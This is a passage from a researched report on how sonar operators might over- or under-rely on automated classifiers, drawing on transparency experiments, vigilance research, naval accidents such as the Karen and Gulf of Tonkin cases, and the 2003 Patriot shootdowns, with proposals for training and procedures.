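One possible remedy is to show the operator the aid's measurements without its label. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested something close to this with 142 students. Each student did 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without one. Some students saw no extra information, while others saw a medium or high amount on the same kind of bar graphs as before.

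When there was a recommendation, students with extra information chose the right vehicle on 91% of missions, significantly more often than students without the information. The information made no significant difference when there was no recommendation. However, a direct test did not show that the benefit depended on having a recommendation, so this contrast is only suggestive.

The students examined the information slightly more carefully when they had to decide for themselves. They correctly judged whether it was accurate on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one, but the extra care did not lead to better choices. The result gives little support for hiding a classifier's label to make operators think harder, although students comparing numbers on a map had much less expertise to draw on than a sonar operator has.

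### Letting people choose how much to see

Designers could also let operators choose when to open the detailed display. People might read the details more carefully if they had asked for them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this option in two experiments with 73 and 88 students, again with the vehicle task. The aid was right 80% of the time. Each student did 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high and 50 with a choice between the two.

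Students chose high transparency on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it didn't make them wait longer. In the second experiment, 21 students never chose it and 12 always did. In the first, students chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but hardly more often for missions where a mistake would cost them more money (40% against 37%).

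Having the choice did not make people better at telling right advice from wrong than either fixed display did. Fixed high transparency did not significantly improve this measure overall either, so the choice may have had little benefit to add to. Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of their group's experiments with the vehicle task, including these two. On average, high transparency made people more accurate and faster, lowered their workload and raised their trust. It also made them more likely to agree with the aid, and did not significantly increase how often they rejected wrong advice. The pooled result is more dependable than any one experiment, but it comes from one research group and one kind of task.

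For sonar, the way people chose when to see the aid's reasons is more worrying than the lack of benefit. An operator who opens the reasons only for contacts that seem difficult will not open them when the aid mislabels a submarine that sounds like an ordinary fishing boat. The students' indifference to the stakes suggests that telling operators a contact could be important may not be enough to make them look. But the stakes in the experiment were small sums of money, and a crew at war might be more careful.

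### Avoiding a collision

Two studies using simulated ships found weaker benefits. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a ship to avoid another on a collision course. They had learned a navigation rule that generally meant turning right to pass behind the other ship. An aid recommended which way to turn, and sometimes chose left because this was safer or more efficient.

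In the first experiment, 72 psychology students learned beforehand that the aid weighed safety, efficiency and the navigation rule. Its recommendations to turn were correct on 28 of 32 trials. The students followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier study by the same group. Pharmer and colleagues think people became more willing to break the rule once they knew the aid had considered it.

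This is weak evidence for transparency because the students in the new experiment had a different aid as well as a fuller description of it. The aid in the earlier study did not take the rule into account. The paper is also inconsistent, since its results section reports that the ships passed at safer distances than before, while its general discussion reports no difference.

The students were not much better at picking out the aid's errors. They followed 72% of its correct recommendations to turn and 68% of its wrong ones. The 68% is lower than the 85% in the earlier study, which is encouraging, but it is based on only four wrong recommendations per person.

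In the second experiment, half of the 56 students saw a confidence score with each recommendation. The scores had no detectable effect on how often students followed the aid, how safely they steered or how much they trusted it.

### Finding the hostile ship

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, used a task closer to the sonar operator's problem of building up evidence about several contacts. They recruited 128 people online and analysed the results of 126. Each participant moved a ship around a screen with six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves. About a quarter of the six ships' moves were random, so participants had to watch for a pattern over many steps. They could take between five and 35 moves before naming the hostile ship and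 its behaviour.

After the first five moves, an aid highlighted the most suspicious ship. Half of the participants also saw a line of text giving the reason, such as that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves. The aid was right 87% of the time, while participants were right on 75% of trials with its help and about 50% without it.

| | No reasons shown | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|
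| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 5.49 |
| Advice followed, all trials | 86% | 88% |
| Advice followed when wrong | 68% | 74% |

The reasons had a statistically significant effect only on trust, not on accuracy or on how many moves people made before deciding. Participants got only 16 trials with the aid, and most saw about two wrong recommendations, so only a large effect on how often they caught errors would have shown up.

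Participants did read the text at first, pausing for 2.3 seconds when it appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before. Patton and colleagues suggest that they may then have ignored it because it was below the main display, or because remembering the ships' movements already took all their attention. The text may also have added little new information, since participants who had picked the right ship identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, with or without the reasons.

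Another possible explanation is that the aid's reasoning was easier to check in the vehicle task, where all the necessary information was on the screen. In the hostile-ship task, a participant who read "13 of the last 15 moves" could check the claim only by remembering those moves. A reason that people cannot check might raise their trust without improving their decisions.

### What would matter for a sonar operator

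None of these experiments involved classifying sonar contacts, and nearly all the participants were students or members of the public. Some evidence does come from professionals. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis on ships that steer themselves, reports an experiment in which 34 navigators supervised a collision-avoidance system. Transparency affected their situation awareness and performance, but not their workload. *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) found benefits in two experiments on automation that ran individual parts of an industrial plant, but not in a third, where the automation carried out whole procedures. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024), a review of 17 studies, found a generally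 positive trend that varied with the task and the display.

For a sonar operator, the effect of showing reasons would depend largely on whether the operator could check them against the raw sound. If the display attributes a label to tones at 50 and 100 hertz, the operator can look for those lines on the LOFARgram, which keeps several minutes of history on the screen. Being able to check makes this closer to the vehicle task than to the hostile-ship task. But when a contact is too faint for the operator to see the lines, the reasons may persuade the operator without helping them judge whether the label is right.

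The vehicle task was also unusually favourable because its display showed the aid's actual calculation, whereas the reasons shown for a neural network's label may not reflect how the network chose it.

The operator would also need time to check. The students had 25 to 60 seconds for each mission, close to the 30 to 45 seconds Amick gives for analysing a contact, but they had nothing else to do. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in their group's earlier work, transparency did not offset the harm from time pressure or a second task. An operator with dozens of beams to search might therefore glance at the reasons, find them sensible and move on.

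The layout could make checking quicker. Gegoff and colleagues think their displays saved time because they used symbols and graphs, whereas many earlier ones used text. A sonar display could mark on the LOFARgram the lines that the classifier used. Any strong line left unmarked would then stand out, as a missing storm symbol did in the vehicle task, and might lead the operator to a sound that did not fit the label. Trained operators would have to try such a display on clear and faint contacts, with a full workload, to find out whether it helped them catch wrong labels or only made them agree with the classifier more often.

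## What goes wrong at sea when operators rely too much or too little

Experiments measure how often people accept or reject an aid's advice, but at sea the harm depends on what the crew does next. If an aid fails to flag a submarine, the operator may stop looking for one. If it labels the submarine a trawler, the officers may plan their next move as if it were one. An operator who dismisses a correct alert loses a contact that the aid had detected. Operators who have left the listening to a machine for years may be unable to take over when it fails.

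The public evidence for these failures is indirect. In the naval cases, from the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 to the Irish Sea in 2015, people misjudged sounds, and the accounts mention no automatic classifier. The best-documented military case of people relying too much on a machine comes from air defence, where US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

### When the aid gives no alert

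Suppose a classifier scores a submarine just below its alert threshold. The display shows no flag, so the operator spends the next few minutes on other beams that are flagged, and the submarine's faint tonal fades before anyone examines it. Wylie and Mackie point out that, for practical purposes, a ship has not detected anything until its operator reports it, so the officers in this case would never learn that they had a decision to make.

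Research on vigilance, which began with submarine hunting, supports part of this account. During the Second World War, the British military found that airborne radar operators searching for submarines started to miss blips after about half an hour. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by having people watch a pointer that moved one step a second round a blank dial and occasionally jumped two steps. They missed many more of the double jumps after the first 30 minutes. Arrabito, Abel and Lam, in *Methods for Mitigating the Vigilance Decrement in an Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*, review this work and later experiments, some of which found a similar decline in people monitoring sonar signals.

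Sonar watches typically last two to three hours on helicopters and eight to twelve on ships and submarines, and days or weeks can go by without a target. Arrabito and colleagues expect attention to fade less when operators listen than when they watch a screen, because they can hear a sound while looking elsewhere. But they had no data on how well operators detect targets at sea, so how much attention fades on a real watch is unknown.

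Because of the prevalence effect, an aid could also make operators more alert to the contacts it flags and less alert to the rest, which include every submarine it has missed. In the earlier example, about 6% of flagged contacts were submarines, compared with 0.25% of unflagged ones. This difference in alertness is a prediction, and the nearest evidence that Arrabito and colleagues cite comes from flight simulation rather than sonar. In that study, people became less vigilant while watching for failures in the automation.

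### What the crew did not hear in the Irish Sea

Crews can also misinterpret the absence of a sound when they are not using a decision aid. On 15 April 2015, a dived British submarine was crossing the Irish Sea at 10 knots. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the stern trawler Karen* (2016) describes how its sonar operators picked up a new contact at 3:56 pm, once the noise of other vessels no longer hid it. They analysed its shaft speed, propeller and general sound. They heard no trawl noise, which comes from nets and cables moving through the water or along the seabed. Mainly for this reason, the command team decided the contact was a small merchant ship.

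It was the *Karen*, a 19-metre trawler fishing for prawns. Nine minutes later, the submarine caught the trawler's fishing gear and dragged the boat backwards at about 7 knots, pulling its stern under water. One of the two cables had already run out freely. The other snapped after about half a minute, and the investigators believe the trawler would otherwise have capsized. None of the four crew was hurt.

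The investigators think the operators could not have picked out a cue as subtle as trawl noise among so many noisy vessels. The Royal Navy's own review found that training had probably led sonar teams to expect trawl noise from every vessel that was fishing. When the teams did not hear it, they classified almost every nearby contact as a merchant ship.

A rough calculation shows that the absence of trawl noise was weak evidence that a contact was not a fishing vessel. Tracking data showed 61 fishing vessels and eight other vessels in the area. If the operators could hear trawl noise from half of the fishing vessels and none of the others, about 79% of the contacts without trawl noise would still be fishing vessels. The operators would have to hear trawl noise from 87% of the fishing vessels before a contact without it was equally likely to be something else. They had other clues, and a deep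 submarine cannot receive the tracking data, but the investigators considered the concentration of trawlers predictable.

The same mistake had contributed to a worse accident in November 1990, when the submarine HMS *Trenchant* hit the gear of the trawler *Antares* off the Scottish island of Arran. The *Antares* sank and all four of its crew died. According to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch, the submarine's command team had also taken the absence of trawl noise to mean that the vessel was not fishing.

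What an operator can infer when an aid does not flag a contact likewise depends on how often the aid flags the kind of submarine that might be there. The aid in the earlier example flags 78% of submarines, so if it does not flag a contact, the chance that the contact is a submarine falls from 1% to 0.25%. But if all the submarines in the area are very quiet and the aid flags just 20% of that kind, the chance falls only to 0.9%. An operator who knew just the overall figure would be far too confident that an unflagged contact was not a submarine.

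### A label can change what the operator hears

When an aid names a contact, the operator can check the label by listening, but the label may affect what the operator hears. Mackie (1974) describes an experiment on this problem in *Research on Factors Influencing the Interpretation of Sonar Signals*. His team had noticed that sonar instructors listening to recordings often seemed to hear clues that other people could hardly make out. The instructors knew what the recordings were, so they may have heard what they expected to hear.

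In the experiment, experienced sonar operators listened to recorded contacts and reported the clues they heard. The researchers suggested what each contact might be. Half the suggestions were true and half were false but plausible, and the operators did not know which. The suggestions changed the clues they reported, and how often they reported a clue depended on their stereotype of that kind of vessel.

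This is the most direct evidence that a wrong label could mislead a sonar operator, because the participants were professionals doing part of their normal job. If a classifier labels a submarine "trawler", the operator may listen for a trawler and think they hear one. They would then sincerely report having checked the label, even though it had influenced what they heard.

People made the suggestions in the experiment, however, and operators might treat a machine's label with more or less suspicion. The participants also had no visual display. Mackie suspected that a display would not remove the problem but did not test this. His summary does not give the size of the effect, which was in a confidential report.

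Another experiment in the same programme shows that a quick check may achieve little. Experienced submarine sonar operators on a refresher course classified each recording four times, with more information each time.

| What the operators had to go on | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| First impression after 10 seconds | 39% |
| Listening as they liked, for up to five minutes | 44% |
| Their own answers about eight standard clues, plus a count of the propeller beat | 49% |
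| The correct clues and beat count | 57% |

An operator who accepts a label after a brief listen is in a similar position to the operators in the first row. Those who went through the clues one by one did better but were still wrong about half the time. They had no classifier, and modern displays may give better evidence. Even so, an operator whose own answer is so uncertain will often have no good reason to overrule a wrong label.

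### How doubt disappears on the way to the command team

An operator may think a contact is probably a merchant ship. If the officers hear only "merchant ship", they may treat the label as a fact and base other estimates on it, as happened with the *Karen*.

The command team had to find a combination of range, course and speed that fitted the contact's changing bearings. In the simplest case, the submarine heads straight for a contact that is crossing its path at right angles, and

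range = contact's speed / rate of change of bearing,

with the bearing measured in radians. Suppose the bearing changes by 3 degrees, or 0.052 radians, a minute. A merchant ship doing 10 knots covers about 338 yards a minute, so it would have to be about 6,400 yards away. A trawler doing 2.8 knots, the *Karen*'s actual speed, would be only 1,800 yards away. The real geometry was more complicated, but the Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the wrong label led the team to overestimate both the trawler's speed and its range.

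Shaft speed can mislead in the same way, because a trawler needs a lot of power to pull its net slowly. When the *Karen* was trawling, its shaft normally turned 213 to 240 times a minute, or about 80 turns per knot. Someone who assumed it was doing 10 knots would have calculated fewer than 25 turns per knot.

The label also determined which safety rule applied. Under Royal Navy guidance, submarines were to stay at least 4,000 yards from any possible fishing vessel, even one that did not seem to be fishing. The submarine was deep enough to pass safely under a merchant ship, and its commanding officer had decided that carrying out the usual avoidance procedure for every contact was impractical. Close passes with supposed merchant ships had therefore become normal.

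The fishing-vessel rule only works if the command team knows about the operator's doubts. A contact that is 70% likely to be a merchant ship and 30% likely to be a trawler could still be a trawler, so the submarine should keep its distance. If the operator or an aid reports only the more likely label, the officers have no reason to apply the rule. The navy's review concluded that the team should have treated the *Karen* as a fishing vessel, since a deep submarine could not confirm by sight that it was anything else.

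Small doubts also add up when there are many contacts. If a team is tracking ten contacts, each label has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. Officers can't see this on a plot that shows the labels without any sign of doubt.

People made the decisions about the *Karen*. A computer plotted the bearings, but the investigators mention no automatic classifier. A label from an aid would come at the start of the same chain of reasoning, and the officers might take it more seriously than an operator's hesitant opinion, though this last point is conjecture.

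Equipment faults can also deprive officers of information. In *All at Sea with User Interfaces*, Fay, Stanton and Roberts discuss the American submarine USS *Greeneville*, which surfaced underneath the Japanese fishing and training vessel *Ehime Maru* in February 2001. A control-room screen for sonar data was not working, so the officers had less information about nearby ships. The broken screen was only one of several causes. US investigators also found that the command team had not analysed its contacts properly, had rushed safety procedures and had overloaded its sonar teams.

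### Twenty-six torpedoes in the Gulf of Tonkin

In the *Karen* incident, the crew wrongly thought a contact was harmless, whereas in the Gulf of Tonkin a crew heard threats that were not there. On the night of 4 August 1964, the American destroyers *Maddox* and *Turner Joy* were off the coast of North Vietnam, where patrol boats had attacked the *Maddox* two days earlier. According to the U.S. Navy's *USS Maddox Report of Tonkin Gulf Action of 4 August 1964* (1964), the *Maddox* took evasive action against at least 26 sonar contacts that its crew had classified as torpedoes. The ship's own report counted only the first three as real.

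The report attributes the false contacts to noise inside the ship, low-flying aircraft, possible patrol boats and the sound of the ship's own propellers reflecting off its rudders. The *Maddox* was travelling at over 30 knots, but its sonar team was used to exercises at 15 to 20 knots and did not know how the ship sounded at the higher speed. The crew also had good reason to expect torpedoes after the earlier attack. This fits Mackie's finding about expectations, but the ship's report cannot show how much expectation contributed to the false contacts.

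During the action, nobody on the *Maddox* thought it appropriate to question the torpedo reports. This was reasonable as long as the crew used the reports only to steer the ship, because an unnecessary turn did little harm and ignoring a real torpedo could sink them. But the same reports were much weaker evidence that North Vietnam had attacked, and a decision to retaliate needed a higher standard of proof.

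Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, afterwards sent a message saying that many of the reported torpedoes were doubtful and that overeager sonar operators might be partly to blame. He suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. War History Online's *Deep Water, Dark Secrets* quotes the message.

The United States bombed North Vietnamese naval bases on 5 August anyway, and not only because of the sonar reports. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a study by Robert Hanyok, argues that the strikes are hard to imagine without intercepted communications that seemed to confirm the attack. Hanyok adds that the incident led Congress to pass the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which let President Lyndon Johnson intervene in Southeast Asia as he saw fit. According to HistoryNet, the study rejects the belief that there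 was a second deliberate attack. If there wasn't one, even the three torpedoes that the ship's report accepted were presumably false detections.

The ship's report does not mention a machine that classified the sounds. The case is still relevant to decision aids because an alert may be good enough to justify a quick turn but not an attack. If the display does not show this difference, people further up the chain of command could use the alert for a decision it cannot support.

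### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire missiles at them largely automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three crew members.

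In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, written for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) concluded that several conditions led Patriot's operators to automation bias, an unwarranted over-reliance on automation. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but this information never reached the operators' training or procedures. After the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its users came to value "trusting the system without question." The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and trained crews in fixed routines more than in judgement.

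The crews may have been able to prevent the deaths. According to *Developing AI Trust* (2024), a paper on testing military AI, they had time to examine the radar tracks and stop the launches, or to destroy the missiles in flight. The paper blames their failure to do so on training that taught them to trust the system.

Over-reliance was one of several causes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly and that Patriot batteries got little information from other radars. CNAS (2017), a US think tank, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

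The shootings also illustrate the base-rate trap, since friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. US Patriot units fired at 11 targets, nine of which were enemy missiles, so two of the 11 engagements (18%) were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so there was about one mistaken engagement per 20,000 sorties, although many of those flights would not have passed near a Patriot battery.

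Patriot air defence crews may have only minutes to respond to a missile, and the Defense Science Board says the system's automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks. A sonar team hunting a submarine can often follow a contact for longer, though a torpedo warning leaves very little time. Patriot could also start an engagement itself, unlike the sonar aids considered here.

The Patriot crews accepted a label that wrongly identified friendly aircraft as hostile, but a sonar operator who trusts an aid too much might also accept one that wrongly identifies a submarine as harmless. The Patriot mistakes left wreckage and led to official investigations, whereas a missed submarine may leave no sign that anyone made a mistake.

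The Patriot case is therefore weak evidence about how often sonar operators would accept wrong labels, but better evidence about how an organisation can encourage over-reliance, since a navy could also fail to tell its crews about faults that testers had found. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* also lists organisations among the influences on automation bias, alongside users and technical design.

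### When the operator dismisses a correct alert

Under-reliance can also cause a crew to miss a submarine. An operator who has checked dozens of false alarms in a week may dismiss a correct alert as another false alarm and not report it (the cry-wolf effect). The ship then carries on as if the aid had found nothing.

Comments in Wylie and Mackie's destroyer survey help explain why operators were so reluctant to report contacts in peacetime. One chief sonar technician said that on the way home from a cruise, sonar teams commonly got unofficial word to report no contacts. Another said that officers on the bridge would tell operators to turn down the gain to make a contact go away. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that an operator might dismiss an alert because reporting it would be unwelcome, even while believing the aid was right.

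Wylie and Mackie then tested whether attention from superiors changes how well operators perform. Eighteen experienced operators spent about three hours looking for targets in 72 simulated sequences from an active-sonar display, 48 of which contained a target. In the first week, civilian researchers ran the session and asked the operators to report what they would on a routine voyage. A week later, the operators saw the same sequences, but a naval commander in uniform told them that the first session had been practice, that these were recent data containing possible submarines, and that finding every real contact was extremely important.

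The display showed echoes from two kinds of sonar pulse, one that changed in frequency and one that did not. The table shows what changed from the first week to the second.

| Type of pulse | Correct reports | False reports | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing frequency | Down 4% | Down 50% | Rose from 1.09 to 1.47 |
| Single frequency | Up 20% | Down 31% | Rose from 0.69 to 1.13 |

The operators became better at telling targets from noise and more cautious about reporting them. Wylie and Mackie attribute the improvement to the commander's attention, but every operator did the routine session first, so some of the gain could have come from practice, even though nobody had told the operators which of their reports were right. The experiment did not test whether operators should verify a contact before reporting it, and it included no aid whose alerts they could dismiss.

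Operators in the experiment rated each contact they reported as good, fair or marginal, and the contacts they rated more highly were more likely to be real. For pulses of changing frequency, 74% of the contacts rated good were real in the first week, and 94% in the second. Officers who received the reports without the ratings would not know which contacts were most likely to be real.

In war, the pressure would probably go the other way. Half of the survey respondents who estimated the number of false contacts in deep water in wartime expected a ship to meet more than ten a day. One destroyer's executive officer expected crews to waste weapons on false contacts, as they had in the past. Wylie and Mackie feared that officers would then become dissatisfied with the false reports and push operators back towards reporting too little. An aid with a low alert threshold could add to this pressure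 by producing more false contacts, though no wartime record is available to test the idea.

The crew of the submarine that hit the *Karen* dismissed a correct warning. Hull vibration sensors picked up an unusual noise, probably one of the trawler's cables snapping, and the head of the sonar team reported it to the control room about five minutes after the collision. The command team believed there was no risk of hitting a merchant ship, so it concluded that a tile on the hull had come loose. The crew learned about the collision only when a message arrived from shore three hours later. After the *Antares* accident, a sonar operator also reported a strange noise and the trawler vanished from sonar, but nobody connected the two.

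In both cases, the warning came too late to prevent the collision but in time for the crew to offer help. The hull sensors also detected a noise but did not identify it. A classifier that named the sound might have been harder to dismiss, or the crew might have explained away its label too.

### When operators lose the skill to work without the aid

Over months or years, operators who rely on a classifier to identify most contacts may also get worse at recognising them unaided. They would then be less able to catch its mistakes, or to take over if it broke down or had to classify an unfamiliar kind of vessel.

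Mackie notes that sonar operators may need to recognise a sound they have not heard for months or years. His team built a tape player that let operators compare a contact with recorded examples. Experienced operators classified contacts better with it than without it, and those with below-average scores benefited most. In a refresher course, operators' accuracy on one important class of threat, which they had rarely encountered, rose from 18% to 48%, but their accuracy on some other classes fell.

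These results suggest that operators are weak at recognising sounds they rarely hear and that practice helps, but they do not show that using a classifier makes operators worse. Testing that would require measuring operators' unaided performance before and after several months in which some worked with a classifier and others worked without one.

The Patriot case offers some support because officers lost skills they did not practise, but the cause was different. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that some of the skills officers needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". The briefing blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles and did not say that automation was the reason.

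Operators might also learn an aid's mistakes. Mackie warned that operators who never learn what a contact was may assume that they classified it correctly, which reinforces any errors in their judgement. If a classifier mislabels a certain submarine as a fishing boat, operators who treat its labels as the right answers could learn to make the same mistake. They would then be less likely to catch the aid's errors. This is conjecture, and an aid with accurate labels could instead improve operators' judgement by giving them more examples to learn from.

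### Why an accident involving an aid might stay secret

These accounts include no accident at sea attributed to a machine-learning sonar aid. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because navies release little about submarine operations. Five days after the *Karen* accident, the Royal Navy told investigators that no British or other NATO submarine had been within 50 nautical miles. The government did not admit that a British submarine was responsible until September, nearly five months after the accident.

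The early denials may have been honest, because the submarine's commanding officer had not reported the collision when he learned of it. But the Marine Accident Investigation Branch had to wait ten months for the navy's evidence, could not interview the submarine's crew and never learned which submarine it was. It concluded that it did not have enough evidence to determine all the causes.

That investigation took place only because four civilians witnessed the incident, the trawler was damaged, and tracking data showed it moving backwards. If a classifier labelled a foreign submarine as a fishing boat and the operator agreed, there would probably be no witnesses or damage. The navy might have a recording but no particular reason to listen to it again.

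## Training, procedures and testing that bring reliance into line

A navy has to use training, ordinary watches and pre-deployment trials to find out whether operators rely on an aid too much or too little, rather than learn it from accidents.

### Reading about the aid or practising with it

Operators can learn about an aid by reading a document or by using the aid. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. The 60 participants were students and staff at a university, all with some video game experience. Each flew a simulated aircraft alongside another flown by software. In four-minute rounds, the pair had to identify targets as neutral or hostile and then identify the hostile targets' weapons, which meant flying within range of those weapons. The software's aircraft could survive more damage, so it made sense to have it identify the weapons.

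Before the four main rounds, 20 people read a six-page description of how the software worked and what it was good and bad at. Another 20 had a practice round with it. The rest learned only how to give it commands.

| | Read the document | Practised | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Questions about the software answered correctly (out of 3) | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

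The average scores were almost the same, and the differences in the other two rows were not statistically significant. But the groups played differently, especially in the first two rounds. Those who had read the document were quickest to send the software after the weapons, while the group with no preparation did so later. Many of those who had read the document, however, left all the dangerous work to the software, which kept their own aircraft safe but made it impossible to finish early and earn a bonus. Bowers and colleagues consider this too cautious, but that depends on the scoring, and a navy might prefer steady results to occasional high scores.

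People who had practised were more willing to let the software choose its own targets. Several people in the other groups avoided this mode because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment once points were at stake. However, those who had practised also reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and free experimentation.

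The experiment provides little evidence about catching an aid's mistakes, because the software followed fixed rules and never offered a label that might be wrong. The researchers measured trust but did not report how it differed between groups. The interviews are more useful for writing a guide to a sonar aid. Participants valued knowing how the software chose its targets and where it was stronger or weaker than they were, but found its formulas too complicated to use. Eight of the 20 readers needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. A guide for sonar operators might list the kinds of vessel in the training recordings and how often the aid recognises each, and leave out the mathematics. A single overall figure would probably not be enough, since telling Knocton's students the false-alarm rate did not make them better at finding mines.

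### A setting that nobody explained

Operators can raise false alarms when they do not know an important fact about their system. Dorton and Harper, who both worked on human factors at Sonalysts, a company that does research for the US Navy, describe an example in *Trustable AI*. An aircraft carrier was preparing for deployment off Virginia when a junior member of the watch reported a dangerous aircraft. The sailor did not know that the software gave each contact the most dangerous identity it could not rule out. The ship nearly went to general quarters (battle stations) before the officer in charge realised that the aircraft could not possibly be there.

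Such a setting is defensible for the same reason a low alert threshold is, but only if the crew knows about it. One sentence in a briefing might have prevented the false report. After the report, the officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and the whole section, who needed nearly half the deployment to win it back.

Dorton and Harper also collected nine stories from people with experience of naval intelligence, each about an event that made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool. All five stories of lost trust involved difficulty understanding the tool, and three involved errors or false alarms. One person who collected electronic signals knew the tool's strengths and weaknesses well enough to use it to find signals worth examining but rely less on its classifications, which is close to calibrated trust. But nine remembered events from 2021 cannot show how common such behaviour is,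 and people may be wrong about what changed their minds.

### Judging the contact before seeing the label

A procedure could require operators to record their own classification before the aid reveals its label. This would protect them from the effect Mackie found, in which a suggested identity changed the clues that operators reported hearing. It would also make agreement between operator and aid mean more. Take a two-way choice with independent errors, and let a and b again be the operator's and the aid's chances of being right. When they agree, the chance that both are right is

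ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)].

If an operator who is right 70% of the time and an aid that is right 90% of the time judge a contact independently and agree, the chance that they are right is 95%. If the operator just copies the aid's label, agreement adds nothing and the chance stays at 90%. Disagreements are also useful because they show the team where to spend its time. They would occur on 34 contacts in 100, and those 34 would include seven of the aid's ten errors. The gain would be smaller if the same noise misled both the operator and the aid.

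An operator who records an answer before seeing the aid's may still abandon it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students answered every question and rated their confidence before discussing some of the questions with an AI assistant. In 24 cases, the assistant was right four times in a row and then argued against a correct answer that the student was unsure of. The students gave up the correct answer in 96% of these cases. Because everyone had answered first, the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse otherwise. The students were also arguing with a persuasive chatbot rather than looking at a label on a screen.

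The main drawback is the extra time. In the earlier example with 10,000 contacts, operators would analyse the 1,266 flagged ones anyway, so hiding the labels at first would add little work. Judging a random one in 20 of the other contacts would add about 440 contacts, which would take 4 to 5.5 hours at Amick's pace. This sample would be a good check on how the aid labels ordinary ships but a poor way to find missed submarines, because it would contain only about one of the 22 that the aid had failed to flag.

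### Watches without the aid

Operators could also stand some watches without the aid, to keep up their skills and to show how well they do alone. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, written in July 2026, Babick makes the general argument that AI should improve a crew's performance without becoming indispensable. (An XO, or executive officer, is a ship's second-in-command.) Babick therefore says officers should ask what manual process exists if the system fails, whether the crew has trained to work without it, and whether the crew still has the knowledge or it has moved into the tool.

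Babick, a retired naval officer with experience of AI that runs on local equipment, now works for EdgeRunner, so he has a professional interest in another of his demands, that shipboard AI work fully offline. He bases his argument about skills on an analogy with satellite navigation, which he says eroded sailors' ability to navigate by the stars within a generation, and he does not discuss sonar. Mackie's refresher course gives some support for regular practice, but it did not test how often operators would need it.

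Unaided watches can also lower accuracy. In an earlier example, an operator was right 77% of the time alone and could reach 89% with the aid. Working alone on one watch in ten would lower the best possible average to about 88%. That may be acceptable in peacetime, but the loss would fall entirely on the unaided watches, and a submarine might pass during one of them.

A navy could reduce the risk by leaving the aid running but hiding its output from the operator. A supervisor would see any urgent alert, and the operator could compare their own labels with the aid's after the watch. This would still give practice in listening, but less in coping with a real failure, because the operator would know that the supervisor still had the aid. Babick also wants systems to fail "loudly enough that watch standers notice". Crews could rehearse for quiet failures, in which the aid keeps producing labels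 after something has gone wrong with it.

### Inserting contacts whose identity is known

Operators often never learn what a contact was, so trainers could mix recordings of known vessels into live sonar audio and reveal the answers afterwards. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed this kind of feedback to tell good AI assistants from bad ones. The table shows how often the 123 students in the first experiment, who all received feedback, ended up with the assistant's answer when it had disagreed with them.

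| Assistant's record on the first four questions | First question | Fourth question | Fifth question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

By the fourth question, the students had become much more wary of the assistants that made mistakes. But the researchers had picked the first four questions from those the students felt surest about and the fifth from those they felt least sure about. On the fifth, 61% still switched their answer on the advice of an assistant that had been wrong every time, when about 40% would have switched by chance. A general warning is not enough, since all the students had read one telling them that the assistant might be wrong and to think critically.

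If sonar operators respond in the same way, feedback on loud, easy contacts will not prepare them for faint ones. Trainers would need to insert recordings of faint contacts too, including some that the aid gets wrong. They would also have to keep those recordings out of the classifier's training data, or the classifier would appear more accurate than it is.

Learning this way could be slow. With three inserted contacts a watch, an operator who learned as slowly as Strickland's students would need eight watches to move their estimate of the aid's reliability halfway to the true value. Learning would take longer if the operator needed separate estimates for trawlers, merchant ships and submarines.

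Inserted contacts could also change how operators respond to real ones. Adding 100 recorded submarines to the earlier example's 10,000 contacts would double the share of submarines to about 2%. This might keep operators more alert, but it could also make them report more false contacts. More seriously, an operator might dismiss a real submarine as another exercise. Operators should therefore report every contact as if it were real, and the system should identify an inserted one as soon as they report it, before the officers act.

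### Testing the aid on unfamiliar ships and seas

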